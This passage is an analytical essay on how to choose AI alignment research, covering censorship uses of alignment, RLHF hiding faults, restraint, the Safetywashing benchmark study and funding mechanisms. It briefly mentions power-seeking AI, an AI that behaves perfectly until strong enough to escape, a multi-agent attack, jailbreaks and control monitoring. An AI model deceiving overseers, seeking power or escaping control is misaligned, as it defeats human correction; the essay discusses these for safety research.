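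Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would not accept the second row's low value for t. To the objection that moderate power is usually enough to achieve a goal, so an AI would have little reason to seek more, they answer that some goals have no natural limit and that a vastly superior system might need very little effort to take control. To the objection that a trained system may follow a collection of habits instead of pursuing one consistent goal, they reply that such a system could still plan, and that training could select power-seeking habits because they are useful. They consider these arguments credible but not established.

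They also say that an alignment method could in principle leave the risk of misuse unchanged, but they think many current techniques and their likely improvements increase it. They recommend making systems robust, developing ways to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and above all improving governance. This is a case for choosing methods carefully, whereas Casper wants to stop a whole line of research.

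Some misuse of alignment methods is already happening. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann point out that the training that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. China's rules require generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and its internet regulator reportedly has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives acceptable answers. Companies also need a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek's avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

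Private owners can do the same. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone then changed. Censorship in one country can also affect models built elsewhere. Western models give more censored answers in simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the Chinese text they learn from has already been censored.

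A censor can block a list of words without advanced alignment research, and adding a hidden instruction to every conversation takes little money or skill. Advanced methods change the model more deeply. Ball and Hackemann describe instructions added at the time of use as superficial, changes made in post-training as persistent, and removing facts from pretraining data as fundamental. Better methods could therefore make censorship harder to notice and get around. But well-funded states and companies can develop such methods themselves, so stopping public research might hinder them less than people trying to prevent real harm.

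Ball and Hackemann call for several competing models, audits of what companies have aligned their models to, and public education, rather than a halt to alignment research. They define misuse as anything that violates internationally recognized human rights or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. People will still disagree about how to apply such a definition. For instance, *What just happened?* describes three of the six kinds of harm listed in an early Anthropic paper as ideological, including offensive language and the reinforcement of social biases.

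### Removing the warning signs

Alignment training may also hide problems by removing the faults that people can see. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which testers can recognize 60, and training removes 54 of those. Testers will see 90 percent fewer faults, but the model will still have 46, including the 40 that they cannot recognize. Critics of RLHF make this argument because the method penalizes only what human judges recognize as bad. They worry that researchers who trust the improved results will stop working on the remaining faults.

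The public might draw the same conclusion. Nielsen expects AI to bring large benefits soon and companies to solve many small problems, so people who worry about catastrophe will keep seeming wrong. He also thinks major disasters would change what governments are willing to do. On this view, a method that prevents early, survivable accidents could delay the political response to later, more serious ones.

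The obvious objection is that the early accidents would hurt people. A model with no safety training would help anyone who asked for advice on making anthrax, and leaving it that way to alarm the public would be hard to defend. The benefit is also uncertain, because companies often respond to visible failures by fixing the fault and carrying on. According to Nielsen, the embarrassment over Tay helped encourage OpenAI and Anthropic to develop RLHF and Constitutional AI. Tay's failure led to better products and did not stop the AI race.

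Alignment training has not prevented warnings so far. The Hugging Face attack came after years of work on making models behave, and OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults its own tests revealed. Much safety research consists of looking for faults, so cutting back the whole field could leave people with fewer warnings. The concern that alignment training prevents warnings applies mainly to methods that suppress a behavior without checking what caused it.

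OpenAI responded to the failures of 2026 by pausing some training and adding lasting precautions, but the failures didn't stop development for long.

### More research and a slower pace

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks that alignment research needs to go together with an ability to slow down. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three things that safe development depends on:

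- *safety progress*, the ability to build more capable systems safely;
- *risk evaluation*, the ability to judge how dangerous the next step is;
- *capability restraint*, the ability to hold back when a step isn't safe yet.

The argument for restraint is that safety work takes time, and at some stage there may be too little time to make the next generation of systems safe. Automating alignment research would help a lot, but the automated researchers would still need enough time. Carlsmith says that people who admit time could run short and still reject restraint are in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die".

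Alignment research and restraint can both widen the safety margin, but neither replaces the other. Restraint alone postpones the problem, and safety research may finish too late unless AI development slows. Carlsmith particularly wants societies to "build the brakes", meaning create the option to slow down even if they don't use it immediately. This should require less sacrifice than a pause, because people can keep the benefits of AI while the evidence of danger is weak.

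He thinks the main difficulties are practical, and is fairly pessimistic even about regulation within one country. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of chips from a few suppliers, so governments could monitor the supply. Better algorithms are much harder to control. Suppose an agreement prevents 95 percent of the world's AI computing from going into stronger models, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After about 4.3 years (log₂ 20), the other 5 percent could do what all of it could do at the start.

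Spillovers from alignment research would also matter during such a pause. If ideas from that research made algorithms improve 10 percent faster, the 5 percent would catch up in about 3.9 years, shortening the useful part of the pause by nearly five months. The parties to an agreement that allows alignment research to continue therefore have some reason to care which kind is done and who sees the results.

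Carlsmith expects an agreement to be harder to design if it also has to cover when development can resume. An international body could tell everyone to stop without knowing much about their models, but it would have to evaluate a new model before approving it, and countries might have to share algorithms they would prefer to keep secret. He also worries that restraint could concentrate power in whichever project remains, or benefit authoritarian governments. A badly run pause could turn people against safety measures without making anyone safer.

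Decker also objects that if only the leading companies slow down, less careful ones will catch up, and he thinks today's leaders are at least reasonably concerned about safety. *AI 2040* proposes to avoid this by slowing every project in the world and monitoring newly made chips. That answers the objection only if enough countries agree, and Decker doubts they would.

However, difficulty alone isn't a good reason to choose alignment over restraint. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that safety researchers are eager to make huge efforts to overcome huge technical obstacles, but tend to dismiss slowing down AI as soon as they see that it would be hard. She argues that people should think properly about attempts to slow AI before rejecting them, not that every such attempt is wise.

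### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about how hard alignment is. Suppose researchers will complete 5,000 researcher-years of work before dangerous systems arrive, and a larger budget would add 1,000. The extra work decides the outcome only if alignment takes between 5,000 and 6,000 researcher-years. If it takes 500, as someone who agrees with Decker might think, the extra researchers mostly bring good products sooner. If it takes 100,000, they won't finish, and any speed-up they cause makes things worse. The case for a larger field is therefore strongest when alignment is hard but solvable in time. AI systems that do research could make much harder problems solvable in time, if people can check the results.

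Some people think solving alignment is far out of reach. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd observes that those who put the chance of doom at around 99 percent want to stop general AI development entirely because every other plan looks worse to them, even though they don't expect to succeed. He notes that experienced researchers such as Christiano and Rohin Shah have considered the same arguments and are much less pessimistic. Because the two groups disagree, their public messages partly cancel each other out.

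The sources also differ on who should control powerful systems. Like Casper, Decker fears what people will do with AI. He isn't worried that it will escape human control, and he thinks the greatest problem may be keeping it from carrying out people's orders. Yet he would prefer a monopoly to a crowded race, because a company with few competitors is freer to delay a risky release. Casper wants taxes and regulation to limit such companies. *AI 2040* proposes letting competitors catch up so that no chief executive or head of state has sole control. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *ASI existential risk* thinks that only a fully aligned superintelligence would provide lasting safety, but that it would have to replace existing governments, which would resist.

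People also disagree about whether visible failures will make anyone more careful. If they will, it may be enough to have plans ready, and Nielsen wants people to develop ideas now so that governments can use them after a disaster. Carlsmith likewise thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms more of the world. Decker's approach relies on failures even more, since engineers must find each fault before they can fix it. All three need the important faults to become visible while people can still correct them. Alexander's prisoner would give his captors no such warning, because he would behave perfectly until he was strong enough to leave.

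## Choosing safety research that adds little to capability

People who want more alignment research and people who want less could agree to prefer projects that make AI safer without making it more capable. Such projects are hard to recognize because funders have to choose before anyone can measure how the finished method affects a model's general ability. Funders therefore need an indirect sign, such as whether stronger models already do better on the relevant safety benchmark, or whether companies would pay for the research anyway.

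### Reporting both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers report how a method affects both its safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs, and a standard measure of general capability, such as accuracy at recognizing images or an agent's score in Atari games. A method should improve the balance between safety and capability, and more cautious researchers can look for methods that barely affect capability.

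A method's safety gain should be compared with the gain that ordinary progress would have brought. Suppose that, across existing image models, each extra point of accuracy comes with 1.5 extra points on a test of detecting unusual inputs. One new method raises accuracy by six points and detection by ten. Another raises detection by eight and leaves accuracy unchanged. The first method improves detection more, but nine of its ten points would be expected from its higher accuracy. It therefore adds one point beyond the trend, while the second adds eight.

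Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of capability gains that can improve safety and of safety work that can improve capability. An agent that understands the world better can do more, and is also less likely to cause damage by accident. Planning further ahead lets a system reach harder goals, and might make it more careful about actions it can't undo. Search engines, advertising systems and translation programs already improve by learning their users' preferences, so a safety project that models the same preferences will probably improve such products too. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

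Some researchers object that they have to advance capability to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can study plenty of neglected problems now, and that the rest of the field will build stronger models without their help. Christiano's experience with debate supports this reply. Debate turned out to need larger models, but many other people were already building them. Some problems appear only in the strongest models, which safety researchers need access to but don't have to build.

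The recommendation works only if researchers choose a good measure of capability. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed after RLHF, so researchers who reported only those exams would have found almost no spillover, even though customers found RLHF models far more useful. Measuring success at long tasks would reveal more today. Testing the model also can't show whether a finding will help other engineers, which is why some interpretability researchers decide case by case what to publish.

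### A single score for capability

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks and Mazeika, examined the benchmarks themselves. They wanted to know which safety scores rise simply because models get stronger. They tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, with between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters, on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, language and mathematics. They then worked in three steps:

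1. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.
2. They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's result on this combination is its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agree.

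The measure of agreement, Spearman's rank correlation, is

1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

The capability score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models. It correlated very closely with the amount of computing used in training, at 96.5 percent for base models.

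The next table applies the method to five invented models. On every test, a higher number is better or safer.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Factual quiz | Jailbreaks resisted | Sycophancy avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.82 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 15 | −1.11 | 35 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 0.61 | 45 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 25 | 0.30 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
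| E | 80 | 55 | 2.02 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 90% | −20% | −90% |

When there are only two capability benchmarks and they tend to rise together, principal component analysis weights them equally, so the score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. Model C is exactly average in knowledge and 0.87 standard deviations above average in mathematics, so it scores 0.87/1.41, or 0.61. This is slightly higher than the score of model D, which does better in knowledge but worse in mathematics.

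The models rank in the same order on the quiz as on capability, except that C and D are swapped. Those two are each off by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. A company that replaced A with E could announce that it had doubled its truthfulness score, when it had built a more capable model that flatters users much more.

### Which benchmarks follow capability

Ren and his colleagues judged the size of the correlations by comparing them with those between familiar tests. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Among chat models, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. The team treated anything below 40 percent as low. The table gives some of the team's results for chat models, again with higher scores meaning safer behavior.

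| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognizing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people like | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Doctoral-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
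| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that helps build weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models did worse on the weapons benchmark, which is unsurprising because it is a knowledge test with the score reversed. The sycophancy result is more informative, since it suggests that building stronger chat models had made sycophancy worse.

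Benchmarks with similar descriptions often had opposite relationships to capability. Researchers classify both jailbreak benchmarks and ANLI, a set of language problems written to fool older models, as tests of robustness to attack. ANLI scores had a correlation of 81.5 percent with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly as capability rose. In image models, too, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs closely followed general accuracy, with a correlation of 97.9 percent, but resistance to deliberately altered images did not.

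BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has two parts. In the first, the questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model can reveal a prejudice by guessing. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −37.3 percent with capability. In the second, the text supplies the answer, so the test mostly measures reading, and the correlation was 76.8 percent. BBQ presents the second part as a comparison for the first, but Google reported results from the second part as a measure of safety for its Gemma models.

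The formula for a score can matter as much as the property it is supposed to measure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model always states confidence c and is right a share p of the time, its Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts. The first measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy, and the second depends on accuracy alone. A model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. A model that is 99 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is overconfident but scores 0.098, which is much better. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy. The RMS calibration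 error in the table, which is based on the first part alone, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

### What the correlations leave open

*Safetywashing* advises safety researchers to focus on problems that persist as models grow and leave the rest to capability researchers. The correlations alone are not enough to support this advice.

A correlation across models doesn't show that research on a property makes models more capable. Taller schoolchildren know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age, but teaching children words doesn't make them taller. Similarly, a larger model may avoid more misconceptions because it knows more facts, while a method that makes a given model more truthful might not change its other abilities. Goodfire's training did roughly this when it reduced false claims without changing average test scores, even though scores on hallucination benchmarks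 mostly rise with capability. Even a correlation of 80 percent leaves 36 percent of the variation in rankings unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), so some methods could improve safety without improving capability.

A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a safety method will leave capability unchanged. Resistance to jailbreaks had only a moderate, negative relationship with capability, but training one reasoning model on curt refusals halved its accuracy. The team also left out interpretability and anomaly detection, which lacked well-established benchmarks, so its approach can't assess the interpretability research that influenced H3 and Hyena. The most direct evidence about a safety method comes from applying it to one copy of a model and measuring the effects on both safety and capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

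*Safetywashing* expresses doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. Early work on image models that cope with blur and noise used safety scores that corrected for general accuracy, but later work drifted back to uncorrected scores. The paper therefore favors benchmarks with the correction built in. This drift is a good reason to design benchmarks carefully, but a correlation across models still doesn't measure the effect of a single project.

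*Safetywashing* seems too critical of *scalable oversight*, which is research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. The paper points out that this research often uses GPQA and QuALITY, two benchmarks whose scores closely follow capability, and concludes that many of its methods are capability research under another name. But an oversight experiment can use the same questions to measure how well people judge answers. Suppose that non-experts answer 35 percent of a set of science questions correctly on their own and 60 percent after watching two AI systems debate. The safety result is the 25-point gain in people's accuracy, and the models' own scores might not change at all. The criticism does apply to projects that report only a higher score for the model.

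Scale may also solve a problem too slowly. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 10 percent of difficult cases, and each new generation halves that rate. The correlation with capability would be perfect, but the rate would take ten generations to fall to about one in 10,000, and people would be harmed in the meantime. If models become dangerous in some other way after three generations, a fix in the tenth comes too late. A high correlation means only that stronger models do better than weaker ones, so a problem that shrinks with scale may still be urgent.

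The correlations are also fairly rough. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39 percent, positive or negative, one time in 20. The uncertainty is greater here because some of the 26 chat models are related: eight belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Strong results such as those for TruthfulQA would still hold, but small differences between the weaker ones mean little.

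The correlations can also change. All the models tested came out in 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common. TruthfulQA scores had been less closely correlated with capability among weaker models, and the researchers thought the correlation for sycophancy might change in the same way. Developers can also change a correlation by training for a property. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused far more jailbreak requests. *Safetywashing* recommends that developers check the correlations again whenever training methods change.

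A benchmark can pass the test even if it measures nothing, because random scores would have close to zero correlation with capability. The team says that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, but people could easily overlook this caveat once funding depended on the correlation.

### A fund with a threshold

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a financial incentive for choosing safety research that adds little to capability. An independent organization would help AI companies find partners with whom to share computing, data and some research results. Such deals are rare because competitors struggle to agree on intellectual property and verify that everyone keeps to the terms. The organization would handle both problems and charge a fee on every deal. Companies would join voluntarily because the deals would be worth more than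 the fee, and a company that bypassed the organization would lose access to later deals.

The deals would speed up AI, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from the speed-up. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. The money would go to alignment research, but only to projects whose measured correlation with capability falls below a threshold.

Kapelko derives the threshold from a model of a race between companies. Let F be the fund's yearly spending and ρ (rho) the share of it that ends up advancing capability. Each year, the rate at which safety research makes progress increases by α(1 − ρ)F. Capability grows at a rate of μ₀ + κρF, where μ₀ is its growth without the fund. The constants α and κ measure how much a dollar does for each. The fund can finish the necessary safety work before the leading company deploys a dangerous system only if

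ρ < G / (G + H).

G is larger when dangerous deployment is further off and when a dollar buys more safety. H is larger when more safety work remains and when a dollar that leaks into capability research speeds up capability more. Below the threshold, the spending needed is proportional to 1/[G(1 − ρ) − Hρ].

For example, if G is 3 and H is 1, the threshold is 0.75. A fund needs three times as much money when ρ is 0.5 as it would with no leakage, and 15 times as much when ρ is 0.7. At 0.75 or above, no amount is enough, because extra spending brings the danger closer at least as fast as it brings the solution.

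A more exact version of the model is less encouraging. Safety builds up gradually, so doubling a large fund shortens the time needed for safety work by only about 30 percent. If any of the money leaks into capability, doubling a very large fund nearly halves the time until dangerous deployment. Past some fund size, dangerous deployment would therefore come before the safety work is finished, even with ρ below the threshold. In this model, choosing the right projects matters more than raising more money.

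The weak point is how Kapelko measures ρ, the share of a project's spending that speeds up AI. Kapelko takes it from *Safetywashing*, but the correlations there describe benchmarks, not spending. TruthfulQA's correlation of 81.2 percent doesn't mean that 81 cents of every dollar spent on truthfulness research speeds up AI, and the correlation for sycophancy is negative, which a share of spending can't be. Kapelko also suggests using *Safetywashing* to estimate how much capability a dollar of interpretability research adds, but the paper doesn't cover either interpretability or spending.

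Kapelko concedes that there is no agreed way to measure the spillover from interpretability, so some of it would remain. He argues that the fund would still do no worse than existing donors, who don't measure spillover at all. But it could do worse if its measure is misleading. A fund that filtered projects by benchmark correlations might reject work on hallucinations that leaves general ability unchanged, and accept a project with a noisy benchmark. Applicants would also adapt to the filter. *Safetywashing* lists grant applications among the causes of mislabeled safety research, because researchers gain by describing capability work in terms of safety.

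A funder could keep a threshold but change how projects are measured against it. It could pay part of a grant in advance and the rest after the researchers have applied their method to a fixed model and reported its effects on safety and on several kinds of capability. Over time, the funder would learn which kinds of safety project also tend to increase capability. This approach would still miss ideas that help other people build stronger models, and the results would come only after the researchers had developed the method.

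### What companies already pay for

A funder can also look for research that companies have little reason to do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one research area. They considered three incentives for companies to work in each area: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. The table gives the number of papers in each area and summarizes their view of the third incentive.

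| Research area | Papers | Expected effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, but possibly large |
| Robustness | 10 | Suitable for higher-stakes uses |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and behavior | 9 | May teach developers to build better agents |
| Preventing power-seeking | 3 | Could make products less useful |
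| Honesty | 3 | More reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, apart from allowing wider use |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Valuable as agents become common |

*Model organisms* are simple models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior, much as biologists study diseases in mice. *Safety by design* means looking for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe than today's neural networks.

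Fifty of the 80 papers are about human feedback or interpretability. The main examples of safety research that helped capability also came from these two fields, as one would expect if companies prefer safety research that improves their products. A donor who avoids duplicating the companies' work will therefore often avoid funding research that adds to capability.

Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to progress slowly without outside funding: model organisms, safety by design, and the safety of interacting AI systems. Commercial value only partly explains this list. Companies may avoid model organisms because evidence of deception could encourage regulation or make a company liable for a later accident if it knew about the danger. Research on interacting systems could improve products, but when systems from several companies cause harm together, it is hard to decide who is responsible,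 so each company has less reason to prevent it.

The Hugging Face attack complicates that last prediction, because the agents that worked together were all OpenAI's and the company was clearly responsible. Companies now have a strong reason to study how their own agents behave in groups. The argument for outside funding still holds for interactions between different companies' agents.

The study also found no papers on *control*, which aims to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned, but it didn't list control among the areas that need outside funding. That judgment looks reasonable given that OpenAI was monitoring all of Astra's use of outside tools in 2026.

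The count is an imperfect guide to what companies do. It leaves out unpublished work, and companies may keep some safety research private, for example to hide their defenses from attackers or a useful method from competitors. The researchers' search also missed some relevant papers, including DeepMind's tests of cooperation between AI systems. Governments were also already paying for some of the neglected work. A British research agency had committed £59 million to AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, one form of safety by design.

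Even with a perfect count, a donor would have more to consider. Suppose a grant could pay for ten useful results in either of two areas, and companies would soon have produced eight of them in the first area but only one in the second. The grant would then add two results in the first area or nine in the second. But the second area might be neglected because the work is unlikely to succeed. Delaney and colleagues do not examine whether this is so, or whether the research could do harm. For possible harms, they refer readers to a 2023 review by Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh of ways that supporting alignment research can increase large-scale risks. One concern they take from it is research that makes systems both safer and more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika also mention the risk of a false sense of security.

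Tests for dangerous abilities are an exception to the advice to fund what companies neglect. Companies have good reasons to develop these tests, since passing them can satisfy regulators and reassure customers, but for the same reasons they may prefer easy tests. Hiring outside testers solves only part of the problem, because a tester who depends on the company's business might also be lenient. Delaney and colleagues therefore see a case for governments and philanthropists to fund these tests however much companies spend on them. The tests can also help make AI more capable, because measuring whether an agent can copy itself or work unaided for days gives developers a clear target. A funder might reasonably accept that risk to get a test that the company being tested did not design.
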